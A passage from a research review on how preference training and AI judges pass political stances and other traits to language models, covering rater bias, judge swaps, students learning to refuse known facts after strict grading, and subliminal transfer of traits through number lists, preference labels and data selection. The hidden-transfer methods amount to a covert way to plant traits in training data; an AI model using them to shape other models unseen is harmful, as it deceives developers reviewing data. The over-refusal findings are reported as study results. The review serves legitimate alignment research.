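GRPO has no such fixed target in this experiment, because the researchers left out the KL penalty. For each prompt, they picked one group's answer at random according to the mixture and rewarded the model for choosing it. Always giving the more common answer would earn the most reward, but the model stops learning once all its sampled answers to a prompt are the same. Liu and colleagues suggest this is why GRPO had little effect after DPO, which had already made the models confident in their answers.

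### Opinions or option numbers

The models answered with an option's number, and they seem to have learned the numbers as well as the opinions. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options but kept the numbers in place, the effect of the mixture usually reversed, so models trained on more Democratic answers tended to agree more with Republicans. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, slightly after SFT but strongly after some of the other training methods. Rewording the instructions made much less difference.

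The shift on uncovered questions is harder to interpret because the evangelical answer was a higher-numbered option than the other group's answer on 67 percent of the covered religion questions. A model could learn to pick higher-numbered options and so seem to have acquired evangelical opinions on new questions. Shuffling the options during training, or testing the models with open-ended questions, would show how much of the shift concerns opinions.

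The researchers also couldn't measure how far training had moved the models from their original views, because the base models chose the first option on about 95 percent or more of the questions, regardless of its content.

### Removing a preference with more training

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave a model a preference and then tried to remove it. They first used SFT to make 11 versions of Llama with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each version further on all 11 mixtures.

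A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture removed the preference, however one-sided the model had been before. The agreement scores crossed 0.5 when the new mixture was between 40 and 60 percent Democratic. DPO on an even mixture left most of the preference in place. The version trained only on Republican answers still favoured Republicans after DPO on data that was 60 percent Democratic, and it became roughly neutral only at 70 percent.

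The objectives of the two methods explain the difference. SFT trains the model to reproduce the answers in the new data, so an even mixture pulls it towards giving both answers equally often. DPO adjusts the log-odds the model started with. When half the labels favour each side, the adjustment is zero, so a model that already leans one way keeps that leaning.

GRPO failed completely on the most Republican version of the model, which continued to side with Republicans even when every reward favoured the Democratic answer. The model had probably almost stopped producing Democratic answers, so there was almost nothing to reward.

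Combining DPO and GRPO after SFT made preferences even harder to remove in most cases. With DPO before GRPO, no final mixture brought 4 of the 11 versions of Llama, 5 versions of Qwen or 8 of OLMo to equal agreement. But in these runs, the model had trained on its original mixture in two stages instead of one before the researchers tried to reverse the preference. The extra training could explain some of the resistance, regardless of the algorithms used.

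An earlier preference can also persist in a model whose answers no longer show it. The researchers took versions of Llama that favoured Democrats after two stages of training and halved the changes made by the second stage. Versions that had favoured Democrats all along switched to the Republican answer on 1 percent of the questions they had answered as Democrats, compared with 59 percent for versions that had started out favouring Republicans. So two models with similar value profiles can respond very differently to the same change, depending on the opinions they learned first.

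### Transfer through unrelated answers

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a preference could spread to other models. They chose pairs of trained Llama models that favoured opposite groups and had each model answer 5,000 questions. The questions came from a standard test of commonsense, general knowledge or arithmetic, and none asked for an opinion. They then trained small student models to imitate these answers, a process known as distillation.

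On average, students of teachers that favoured the first group agreed with that group slightly more than students of the opposing teachers. On the covered questions, the teachers' agreement scores differed by 63 percentage points, while their students' scores differed by 5.6 points for OLMo 2 1B, 3.6 for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.5 for Qwen 3 1.7B. On the uncovered questions, the students' scores differed by between 1.0 and 3.8 points.

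The teachers' preferences for certain option numbers could explain part of this transfer. The commonsense test had two numbered options, and the proportion of questions to which opposing teachers answered "1" differed by up to 65 points. But numbers can't be the only explanation, because the students also differed after training on the other two tests, which used lettered options and free answers. The source of the example answers can therefore affect political stances, as it affected Gemini's date confusion, even when none of the answers is about politics. But the measured effect is small, and the students weren't tested on free answers.

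### Raters who share a bias

Liu and colleagues replaced each group with a single opinion. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) instead simulated 60 individual raters with different biases. They took pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and signed each answer with a first name associated with women or men and with Black or white Americans. Four simulated raters voted on each pair. On average, the raters favoured women's names and names associated with Black Americans, but a third of them favoured names associated with white Americans.

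Before preference training, the models used each kind of name about equally often. After DPO, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) gave women's names a probability of 96 percent and names associated with Black Americans 99 percent. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were almost the same. In pairs that differed only in the racial association of the name, the favoured name had received about two-thirds of the votes. DPO turned this two-to-one preference into near certainty, and the opposite preference of 20 of the 60 raters almost disappeared from the model's output.

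The researchers' own method, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), tries to separate the quality of an answer from a trait that raters happen to like. It assumes that rater k prefers answer A to answer B with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ(δ_A − δ_B)),

where r is an answer's quality, δ is 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and θₖ is the rater's bias towards the trait. Training estimates the biases along with the policy, so that a vote for an answer with the trait counts for less if the rater's bias can explain it. This removed 81 to 95 percent of the shift that DPO had caused. The test was a favourable one, because the researchers had generated the votes with the same formula that the method assumes.

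They also tried BA-DPO on MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgements by 227 real people. Ordinary DPO increased the small Qwen model's average answer length from 289 to 385 tokens, and BA-DPO removed about half of the increase. Length is easy to count, but to apply the method to opinions on immigration, a researcher would first need a reliable way to label the stance of every answer.

The formula also implies that labels can show how much the raters' biases differ, but not how much bias the raters have in common. Suppose A has the trait, B doesn't, and the two are equally good. Raters with biases of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 would prefer A 62, 73 and 82 percent of the time. The percentages would be the same if A were better by 1.0 and the raters' biases were −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

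The policy can learn only the bias that raters share, because it isn't given the identity of the rater behind each vote. Ferrara and colleagues found that estimating a single bias for all raters produced almost the same policy as estimating one for each person. But votes alone can't distinguish this shared bias from quality. If all the raters in a pool favor answers that support immigration to the same degree, their labels alone can't show whether those answers were better or merely closer to the raters' views. BA-DPO addresses this by keeping the trait as frequent as it was in the reference model, unless the developer sets another target.

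## Swapping the judge and keeping the training questions

Having a second judge label the same answers is far easier than getting a second group of people to do it. If models trained on two judges' labels for the same answers take different stances, the difference must come from the labels or from chance.

No published study appears to have swapped ordinary judges while keeping the training questions, then reported the trained models' political or moral stances. Some experiments swap judges but measure only ability, while others measure stances but choose the labels without a judge. For example, *PoliTune* (2024) moved Llama 3 8B left or right on the Political Compass, a political questionnaire, by training it on left-leaning or right-leaning preference data. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trained models on survey questions with the answers that either Democrats or Republicans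 favour. In two cases the paper examines, the models took opposite sides on a forum post about a personal dilemma, each arguing the side its training data took on a similar question.

Opposite labels can therefore produce opposite stances, as they also did when Bhatia and colleagues reversed their labels. But nobody seems to have shown that two ordinary judges, such as GPT-4o and Qwen3, label differently enough to have this effect.

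### Labelling stored pairs

The cleanest swap uses stored pairs of answers and DPO. Suppose judges A and B label the same 10,000 pairs and agree on 8,500. The two training sets then differ only in the labels on the other 1,500 pairs, which must account for any difference between the trained models beyond chance. A researcher can read those pairs before training anything. If most contrast a clear answer with a rambling one, the swap will reveal little about values.

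The formula for the best policy gives the size of the effect. Both students start from the same reference log-odds, which cancel when we subtract one student's log-odds from the other's:

difference in log-odds = (gap_A − gap_B) / β.

Suppose judge A prefers an answer supporting immigration to one opposing it in 60 percent of repeated comparisons, and judge B does so in 52 percent. Their reward gaps are ln(0.60 / 0.40), or 0.41, and ln(0.52 / 0.48), or 0.08. With a β of 0.1, the two students' log-odds of giving the supportive answer would differ by 3.25 at the exact optimum, so the odds would be about 26 times higher for A's student.

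This calculation assumes that the labels preserve how strong each preference is. Developers often store only one verdict per pair, and a judge set to give its most likely verdict will choose the same answer every time. Judges A and B would then both label the supportive answer as better, and the data would not show the difference between them. But if B preferred the supportive answer 48 percent of the time instead of 52, the two judges would give opposite labels. Recording the probability of each verdict, or sampling several verdicts per pair, avoids both distortions.

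### Letting each student write its own answers

In PPO and GRPO, only the questions stay fixed. Both students begin as the same model and write similar answers at first, but after a few updates the judges are scoring different texts. If judge A slightly favours answers that take a side, its student will write more of them, which gives the judge more chances to reward one side over the other.

The difference is still an effect of the swap, and it matters to a developer who trains this way. However, the researcher can't trace it to a disagreement about particular answers. Saving the answers from both runs and having both judges score all of them would help. If the judges give similar scores to answers from late in training, the students probably diverged because of earlier verdicts.

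### What to hold equal

Judges differ in strictness, partly for reasons unrelated to their opinions. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the worked examples in a judge's instructions. When most of the examples showed the judge accepting an answer, its acceptance rate rose 20 to 30 percentage points above that of human raters. An equally strong skew towards rejection had little effect.

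A judge's strictness matters most when the student gets a fixed reward for declining to answer, because a lenient judge then rewards taking any side more than declining. In GRPO, adding 0.2 to every score doesn't affect training, but a judge that accepts almost everything often gives a whole group of answers the same score, which provides no training signal. To match the judges' strictness, researchers can adjust each threshold so that all the judges accept the same share of the starting model's answers.

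The order of the answers also needs controlling. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists favouring an answer because of where it appears as a known bias of judges. If the supportive answer always came first, a judge that favours first answers would appear to support immigration. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and discard it if the verdict changes. In a swap, this would remove different pairs for different judges, so it is better to average the two verdicts or drop the pair for every judge.

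Each judge needs several training runs with different seeds. A researcher can also record a judge's verdicts in a fixed table and train a student from the table alone. If training from the table has the same effect as training with the judge, the verdicts are enough to explain that effect. The researcher can then edit a few verdicts to test whether those particular verdicts matter, or assign the same number of rejections to random questions to test whether strictness alone would have had the same effect.

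### Swaps that measured ability

*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides a simple example of a swap. It compares GPT-4o with the researchers' own judge, RISE, which they built on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. They used each judge's preferences to train an in-house model with DPO. On AlignBench, a test of Chinese-language chat, the model scored 7.20 out of 10 before this training, 7.40 with GPT-4o as the judge and 7.60 with RISE.

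The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge compared them in a knockout tournament. The two best and two worst became the training pairs, so judges with different preferences would have changed the answers used for training as well as their labels. The judges were also related, because RISE was first trained to imitate GPT-4o's judgements. GPT-4o evaluated the results too, which might have favoured the model trained with it as judge, although that model came second.

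The paper gives one score per model, with no repeated runs. It describes the overall score as having two parts, language and reasoning, but each of the three overall scores is lower than both of its parts, so some of the figures must be mislabelled or incomplete. None of the scores measures a model's opinions.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) ran a larger swap. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters using GRPO, with five different judges scoring its answers against the same written criteria. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the resulting students scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model, so the choice of judge could matter about as much as training at all. One of the judges, GPT-4o mini, also evaluated the HealthBench answers, but the students also differed on a multiple-choice science test that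 needs no evaluator. Their average accuracy on that test over five seeds ranged from 34.5 to 40.6 percent.

The judges also had very different effects on answer length. In one test, 97 percent of answers from the student of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, reached a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with 16 percent for the student of a small Gemini model and 4 percent for the untrained model. Length could therefore confound a judge swap that measures stances, as in the earlier example of a judge that prefers long answers.

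### Human labels against AI labels on the same pairs

The same design can compare an AI judge with human raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that in early studies, AI feedback worked at least about as well as human feedback on standard benchmarks. But two models can be equally helpful and still differ in their politics.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, set out the comparison formally. For any two answers to a prompt, people have some probability of preferring the first, and the judge has its own probability. The judge is biased wherever the two differ. The researchers propose having the judge label every pair and people label a small share of them. On the pairs with both labels, they calculate the DPO loss once with each. The difference estimates the error that the judge introduces, and they subtract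 it from the loss on the full dataset:

corrected loss = loss on all judge labels − (loss on the shared pairs with judge labels − loss on the same pairs with human labels).

A further weighting is necessary if different models wrote the shared pairs and the rest.

For the biased feedback in the main experiments, the researchers randomly flipped 40 percent of the labels they treated as correct, instead of using a judge's labels as the title suggests. In the test on film reviews, even the "human" labels came from GPT-4o mini. With the noisy labels and a small share of correct ones, ordinary DPO produced reviews with an average positivity of 0.885. The corrected method reached 0.975, close to the 0.988 from training on correct labels only.

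Random label flips are a poor model of a judge with opinions, because they weaken every preference without favouring either side. If people prefer an answer 90 percent of the time, flipping 40 percent of the labels reduces this to 58 percent, while an even split stays even. A judge that favours immigration would turn an even split into, say, 60 to 40. The correction should work for that kind of error too, but these experiments didn't test it on stances.

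Replacing people with a judge also changes how consistent the labels are. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the opposite. For opinions, the claim of low bias is doubtful, because raters from one pool can share a political leaning. The difference in noise is a confound, because if people and a judge lean the same way but the judge is more consistent, its labels will push the student further in that direction. To correct for this, a researcher could randomly flip some of the judge's labels until the judge agreed with itself only as often as the raters agree with each other.

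### What students learn from a judge's mistakes

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports the most detailed evidence on how a judge's verdicts affect a student. Its experiments concern factual questions and when to abstain from answering, not values.

They trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in 814 GRPO runs. The student model either answered a short question or said "I don't know". It received 1 point for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering raised the expected score only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. Each run used 750 training questions and tested the student on about 750 others. The graders included an answer key and five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters. The judges saw the question and the student's answer but not the correct answer.

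The judges' mistakes about individual answers hardly generalised to new questions. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the student had learned which wrong answers that judge would accept. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. Yue and Vance also built graders with deliberate errors to compare different kinds of mistake. The table shows how much of each mistake's effect on training questions also appeared on new ones.

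| The grader's mistake | Share of the effect on new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers picked by a rule with no visible pattern | 1% |
| Rejects right answers to a random half of the questions of each type | 4% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
| Rejects most right answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

A student can apply a judge's mistake to new questions if it can recognise the pattern in the question or in the form of its own answer, but not if the mistake depends on knowing which particular answers the judge got wrong.

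### The capitals of former states

The clearest example involves questions about capitals, such as "What is the capital of the Roman Empire?", none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 of the 270 former states that Yue and Vance tested, and of all 65 present-day states. After training with a strict judge based on Qwen 3.5, it answered "I don't know" for 98 percent of the former-state capitals it could name before, but for only 1 percent of the present-day ones.

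The training data contained 17 questions about capitals of former states, and Llama answered 12 of them correctly. The judge rejected 11 of these correct answers, although it did not rate them as wrong. For example, it gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the right capital for the Roman Republic. The researchers had set the judge to accept only 35 percent of answers so that the student would learn to abstain, and this put the threshold above 0.98.

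The table compares four judges used to train Llama, each at two levels of strictness. At the moderate level, each judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. At the strict level, each accepted about 35 percent.

| Judge | Moderate: rejected, of 12 | Moderate: known capitals refused | Strict: rejected, of 12 | Strict: known capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 6 | 42% | 11 | 98% |
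| Mistral Nemo 12B | 5 | 38% | 10 | 94% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2 | 3% | 8 | 91% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 | 7% | 9 | 89% |

At the strict level, swapping one judge for another changed little. Comparing only these four students could hide the judge's effect, because a student trained with the answer key refused just 2 percent of the capitals. Part of the loss came from strictness, since students trained with about as much abstention overall, but with rejections placed at random, refused 43 to 59 percent. At the moderate level, students trained with random rejections lost at most 5 percent, so most of the loss with the Qwen and Mistral judges came from which answers those judges rejected.

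The moderate results also show why a judge swap needs several seeds. Five runs with the Qwen judge produced refusal rates from 10 to 68 percent, so with only one run per judge, the judges could have ranked in almost any order.

### Changing twelve verdicts

To find out whether the twelve verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance copied the Mistral judge's strict rejections into a fixed table and trained without the judge. Llama then refused 96 percent of the former-state capitals it had known, compared with 94 percent when trained with the judge. For Qwen, the figures were 77 and 64 percent. When the researchers assigned the same number of rejections at random, Llama refused 95 percent of the former-state capitals but also 60 percent of the present-day ones. The random rejections still made the student more cautious, but it separated the two categories less sharply.

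They then edited only the verdicts on the twelve former-state answers. With none rejected, Llama refused 31 percent of the unseen capitals, though the researchers had expected no more than 25 percent. Its refusal rate rose to 85 percent with four rejected, 91 percent with eight and 97 percent with all twelve. Qwen's rate at the same four settings was 15, 41, 81 and 76 percent. Each setting had only two runs.

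The contrast was sharper with a copy of the Qwen judge at the moderate level. Llama refused 5 percent of the questions about capitals when the copy accepted all twelve answers and 90 percent when it rejected them all. In both cases, Llama said "I don't know" to less than 10 percent of ordinary new questions, so the problem was not visible in its overall abstention rate.

Students could also distinguish between categories more sharply than their judges did. The strict OLMo judge rejected 84 percent of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46 percent of those about present-day states. Its student refused 89 percent of the questions about former states and 5 percent of those about present-day states. The gap between the two categories was larger in the student than in the judge for all four strict judges with Llama and for three of the four with Qwen. However, Qwen usually refused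 a smaller share of questions about former states' capitals than its judge would have rejected, so the finding that students become more extreme than their judges fits Llama better.

Training changed how readily the students answered more than it changed which facts they could recall. When the researchers prevented the strict judges' students from saying "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 95 percent of the former states whose capitals it had refused to name, and Qwen did so for 90 percent.

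### Several judges at once

Yue and Vance tried a majority vote of five judges, which could remove one judge's peculiarities, and set it to accept 35 percent of answers. Qwen still refused to give 85 percent of the former-state capitals it had known, and Llama refused 95 percent. The judges mostly rejected the same answers. When one of the four judges in the table rejected a right answer to a question from the same dataset, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 percent of the time.

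A vote might do better with a less strict threshold, because the panel separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately than its members did. At one such threshold, the panel would have rejected only two of the twelve answers for Qwen and four for Llama, but the researchers didn't train a student using that threshold.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues found that plain averaging didn't improve ability either. A student trained on the average of a Gemini and a DeepSeek judge's scores got 0.307 on HealthBench, between Gemini alone (0.296) and DeepSeek alone (0.338). The result rose to 0.347 when they ignored the roughly 5 percent of answers on which the two judges disagreed most. They replaced each such answer's score with its group's average, so GRPO neither encouraged nor discouraged it.

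For values, ignoring disagreements between judges could have the unwanted effect of removing only the judges' opposing preferences. If two judges have opposite views on immigration, some of the influence of both would be removed, but if they share a view, they will rarely disagree about it and their preference will remain in the scores.

### From capitals to opinions

Any conclusion about values from these experiments is an inference. A student model can usually detect from a question that it concerns immigration, and from its own answer which side it supports. A judge that consistently marks down one side therefore makes the kind of mistake that generalised in the experiments, like rejecting a type of question or rewarding long answers. By the same reasoning, a few odd verdicts on particular immigration answers should have little effect on how the student answers new questions.

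The results on strictness suggest that even a weak preference in the judge could shift the student's value profile. A judge may consider both sides of a debate acceptable but score one slightly lower. If a developer then sets a high threshold, most answers on that side will fall below it, and the student could learn to decline whenever it would have taken that side.

There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect. When Yue and Vance rejected 80 percent of the right answers to a type of question, refusals of new questions of that type rose by 39 points, but rejecting 50 percent raised them by only 10. A judge's political preferences may be closer to the 50 percent case. Political answers also vary in tone, detail and accuracy, so stance may explain only a little of the difference in their scores.

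Yue and Vance made the one attempt to move beyond short factual answers. They collected two untrained models' replies to 1,200 harmless requests in ten categories and had two judges score them. They expected the judges to reject some categories much more than others, but no category's rejection rate was more than 10 points above the median. They had no blind spot to study, so they trained no model on this task. Their results on short factual answers also depend on a penalty that kept the students close to their starting point, and the effect was weaker in smaller students.

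### An experiment for a political profile

A similar experiment could test whether ordinary judges change a student's political stances. It could use the 550 questions on 11 topics that Bhatia and colleagues assembled. The student would train on half the questions from eight topics. The test set would contain the other half and all the questions from the remaining three topics. This would show whether an effect extends to new questions on the same topics and to new topics.

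For each training question, a model unrelated to the judges would write a supportive, an opposing and a neutral answer of similar length and quality. The neutral answers matter because a judge may favor neither side but still prefer answers that don't take one. Each judge would then compare all three pairs of answers in both orders, with ordinary instructions to choose the better answer.

The judges should come from different developers, but choosing them by their political leanings may not be enough to make them disagree. Khetan and Khetan picked their three evaluators partly because one had leaned furthest right in their tests, one furthest left and one near the middle. The evaluators' scores still agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. A better approach would be to have ten or so candidates label a few hundred of the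 pairs, then choose four that disagree about stance.

One starting model would go through DPO separately with each of these sets of labels:

- the labels of each of the four judges
- the majority vote of the four
- the labels of human raters for the same pairs
- random labels
- one judge's labels, with only its verdicts on immigration reversed
- labels that always favour the supportive answer.

Comparing the students trained on the four judges' verdicts would show how much the choice of judge matters, and comparing them with the student trained on random labels would reveal any preference the judges share. If the reversed verdicts changed the student's answers on immigration but not on other topics, those verdicts would be the cause. The last set of labels tests whether the training can change the model at all. If even these labels had no effect, finding no difference between the judges'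 students would not show that the choice of judge is unimportant.

Each set of labels would need at least five runs. If a topic's support score typically varies by 0.03 between runs with the same labels, then with five runs per judge, the average scores of two judges' students would have to differ by about 0.04 to stand out from chance. Repeating the experiment with a second starting model would show whether the judges' effects depend on the starting model, as in the earlier example with two reference models and two judges.

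The main outcome would be the log-odds between fixed supportive and opposing answers to the test questions, because it can be measured without an evaluator. Free answers would show whether the change also appears in the text people read. The evaluators of these answers should not include any of the judges or closely related models. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of attitudes to countries, follows a similar rule. Its main evaluator was Claude Opus 4.5, and all the tested models came from other developers. A second evaluator, GLM-4.7, led to the same main conclusions.

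Human raters should also check a sample. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average stance scores from three language models correlated at only 0.63 with human ratings. That test used 100 answers of a kind on which the models had agreed least, so agreement with human raters may be higher on ordinary answers.

A second kind of political test would guard against results that depend on the test's format. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that language models agreed most with left-wing politicians on a Swiss policy questionnaire. But when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, their votes were closer to the centre. Two of them voted "No" on at least 83 percent of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. A judge that made its student more cautious could produce the same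 pattern of "No" votes, and a questionnaire might record it as a shift to the left or right.

If the judges' labels changed the DPO students, the researcher could repeat the swap with GRPO, where each student writes its own answers. The starting model would first have to take each side at least occasionally, because GRPO can't reward an answer that never appears. The judges would need equal acceptance rates, and the researcher would report refusals separately for each topic and side. A fixed table of verdicts would not work because essays almost never recur word for word, but a grader could accept supportive, opposing and neutral answers on each topic at the same rates as the judge, choosing at random within each group. If students trained with this grader ended up with the same profile as those trained with the judge, the judge's preferences about stance would be enough to explain the change.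 Otherwise, something else in the judge's scores, such as a preference for certain lengths or tones, probably contributed.

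## Traits that pass through a judge's scores on unrelated text

A judge can pass a preference to a student by scoring text unrelated to that preference. In some experiments, a judge's favourite animal influenced students that wrote only lists of numbers or invented words. By contrast, even the broadest mistakes that Yue and Vance studied reached only new questions that resembled the training questions. If two judges produce students with different views on immigration, a researcher would naturally start by reading the immigration answers that the judges labelled differently. But if political stances can pass to students the way the animal preference did, reading the training data won't reveal their source.

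### Learning from number sequences

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A teacher model receives a system prompt such as "You love owls" and continues short sequences of numbers. A filter discards every reply that contains anything but numbers. A student that starts from the same base model then learns to imitate the remaining replies without seeing the system prompt. The trained student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

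One proposed explanation is that a model's parameters link "owl" to apparently unrelated tokens, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. Training on those numbers could then make "owl" more likely. Models with different parameters would have different links, which fits the finding that the effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. Cloud and colleagues considered a shared base model necessary, but Feng and colleagues found weak transfer without one.

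The effect also depends on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when the whole model was trained. Feng and colleagues dispute that it is just an artefact of LoRA, because training the whole model also transferred the trait when they used far more data. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest LoRA adapter named the cat as its favourite 87 percent of the time, against 3 percent for a fully trained student. These figures come from whichever learning rate gave the strongest transfer, so they are closer to a maximum than to a typical result.

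A trait can also be present but hard to find. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 percent when tested without a system prompt. The rate before training was 9 percent.

### Labels on a neutral student's numbers

A judge has less control than a teacher, because it only chooses among texts that the student has written. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether this is enough to pass on a trait. Their student and judge were separate copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student had no favourite animal in its prompt and continued each number sequence five times. The judge calculated the log-probability of each continuation twice, once with a system prompt that said it loved cats and once with a neutral prompt. The score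 was the difference:

score = ln P(continuation | cat prompt) − ln P(continuation | neutral prompt).

Suppose one continuation has a log-probability of −40.0 with the cat prompt and −40.5 with the neutral prompt, and another has −30.2 and −30.0. Subtracting the neutral log-probability from the cat one gives the first a score of +0.5 and the second a score of −0.2. The first ranks higher, although the second is far more likely under both prompts, because the subtraction leaves only the preference that the cat prompt adds.

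The highest-scoring continuation became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. The researchers trained one student on these labels and another with the labels swapped, then asked both to pick a favourite from five animals. Under SFT, each student imitated only the answers marked as preferred. The table shows how much more probability the student trained on the unswapped labels gave to the judge's animal, apparently in percentage points.

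| Judge's animal | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.2 | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| Lion | 2.3 | 13.2 | 12.1 |
| Panda | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.5 |

Each of these differences combines one student's shift towards the animal with the other student's shift away from it. Under DPO, the normal labels raised the cat's probability 5.5 points above a control student's, slightly less than the 6.5 points from training on numbers that a cat-loving teacher wrote. The paper appears to report one student per condition, so it's unclear how much of each difference is due to chance.

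When the trained students wrote new answers for a second round of judging and training, the effect strengthened under SFT, where the lion's figure rose from 2.3 to 3.7. Under DPO, it weakened for all three animals, and the cat's figure fell from 13.3 to 8.2. The abstract describes the effect as strengthening in the second round, which matches the SFT results but not the DPO results.

Most developers don't score answers by subtracting one log-probability from another. When Magistrali and colleagues had the judge choose between two lists in writing, the results were inconsistent. When the judge's bias came only from its system prompt, the normally trained student never gave the cat a higher probability than the swapped student did. It gave the lion a higher probability on 12 percent of the test questions and the panda on 34 percent, whereas no effect would give about 50 percent. The researchers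 interpret this as robustness to the judge's bias, but the zero for the cat suggests that the two students did differ, in the opposite direction to the one expected.

A model can also pass on a trait by selecting from existing preference data. In logit-linear selection, a method Feng and colleagues studied, a model calculates how much a system prompt raises its log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. The researchers keep the pairs with the largest increases and train a student on them with DPO. The student can acquire the trait in the system prompt even though nobody writes a new answer or changes a label. A larger β, which holds the student closer to the reference model, made the transfer stronger. So a model that filtered a preference dataset is another possible source of a stance, even if it didn't write or judge any of the answers.

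### Judges that score invented words

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a trait can pass through a judge's scores during GRPO without subtracting a neutral judge's scores. The two students were small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, and they wrote lists of either numbers or invented words. Word lists could not include the names of the animals under study, and number lists could not contain letters.

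Each judge was a copy of the student's starting model, given a favourite animal by either a system prompt or fine-tuning on 400 preference items. The judge scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to that list, and GRPO compared the scores within groups of eight lists. The paper describes this as standard GRPO with a language-model judge, but a judge like the one for Olmo 3 reads an answer and writes a grade. The inconsistent results with written choices are a reason to doubt that the findings apply to such judges.

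Every training run had a partner that started from the same weights and used the same prompts, but whose judge favoured a different animal. For a sloth judge and a lemur judge, the researchers measured each student's preference margin, which is the log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur", averaged over 40 unfinished statements of preference. The transfer score is

S = ½ × (change in margin with the sloth judge − change in margin with the lemur judge).

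The two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals combined to give 48 experiments. The researchers excluded two because too few of the student's initial lists followed the rules. At a 5 percent false-discovery rate, 17 of the remaining 46 experiments showed transfer, meaning that no more than about 5 percent of such findings should be false alarms. All 17 shifts were towards the judge's animal, and six occurred with number lists.

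The number of positive results depends partly on the number of runs. Every experiment that showed transfer had at least 16 pairs of runs, and none of the 11 experiments with only eight pairs showed it. Results varied so much between seeds that a single pair was almost uninformative. Some of the negative results could therefore be effects too small to detect.

In one experiment, some of the text was related to the animals. Early in training, 13 to 18 percent of Qwen's lists in the warbler–slug experiment contained words such as "squishy" and "slithery", and the slug judge gave these lists higher scores. The other findings held when the researchers excluded this experiment.

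### The size of the effect

In the experiments with transfer, S averaged about 0.035. S is half the difference between the two students' log-odds of choosing "sloth" over "lemur", so their odds differ by a factor of e^(2 × 0.035), or 1.07. If the lemur judge's student gives both names equal probability, the sloth judge's student chooses "sloth" over "lemur" 51.7 percent of the time.

These probabilities apply to names in fixed sentences that the researchers wrote. The researchers also sampled the students' own answers in 12 of the experiments. The choice of animal moved towards the judge's favourite in two of them, but neither result was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In another experiment, the choice moved away from the judge's favourite.

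### Four stages in one experiment

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages: emission, absorption, transfer and behaviour. A trait can fail to pass at any of them. The experiment in which fine-tuned sloth and lemur judges scored Llama's invented words shows what happens at each stage.

**Emission** is the effect of the judge's animal on its scores. Several sloth judges and lemur judges, fine-tuned with different seeds, scored the same lists. The gap between two judges' scores varied about 23 percent more from list to list when the judges had different animals than when they had the same one. Judges tended to favour lists that shared letters with their animal's name. On number lists, they instead favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on their animal, and the direction was unrelated to the animal's real size.

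**Absorption** measures whether the judges' differences favour lists that would change the student's preference. GRPO first puts each judge's scores on a common scale within each group of eight lists. We can write a list's score as a + d from the sloth judge and a − d from the lemur judge, so that a is the part they share and d is the part specific to the sloth judge. Let k be how much the student's preference for sloths rises when training makes that list more likely. After one small training step, the changes in the preference margin are approximately

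sloth judge: η × sum of (a + d) × k

lemur judge: η × sum of (a − d) × k,

where η is the learning rate and the sums run over the lists. Half the difference between them is

η × sum of d × k.

The shared part a cancels, and the remainder is positive if the sloth judge tends to favour lists that also push the student towards sloths. Absorption, the correlation between d and k, was only 0.06 for the judges used in training, but 0.23 when the scores of eight versions of each judge were averaged.

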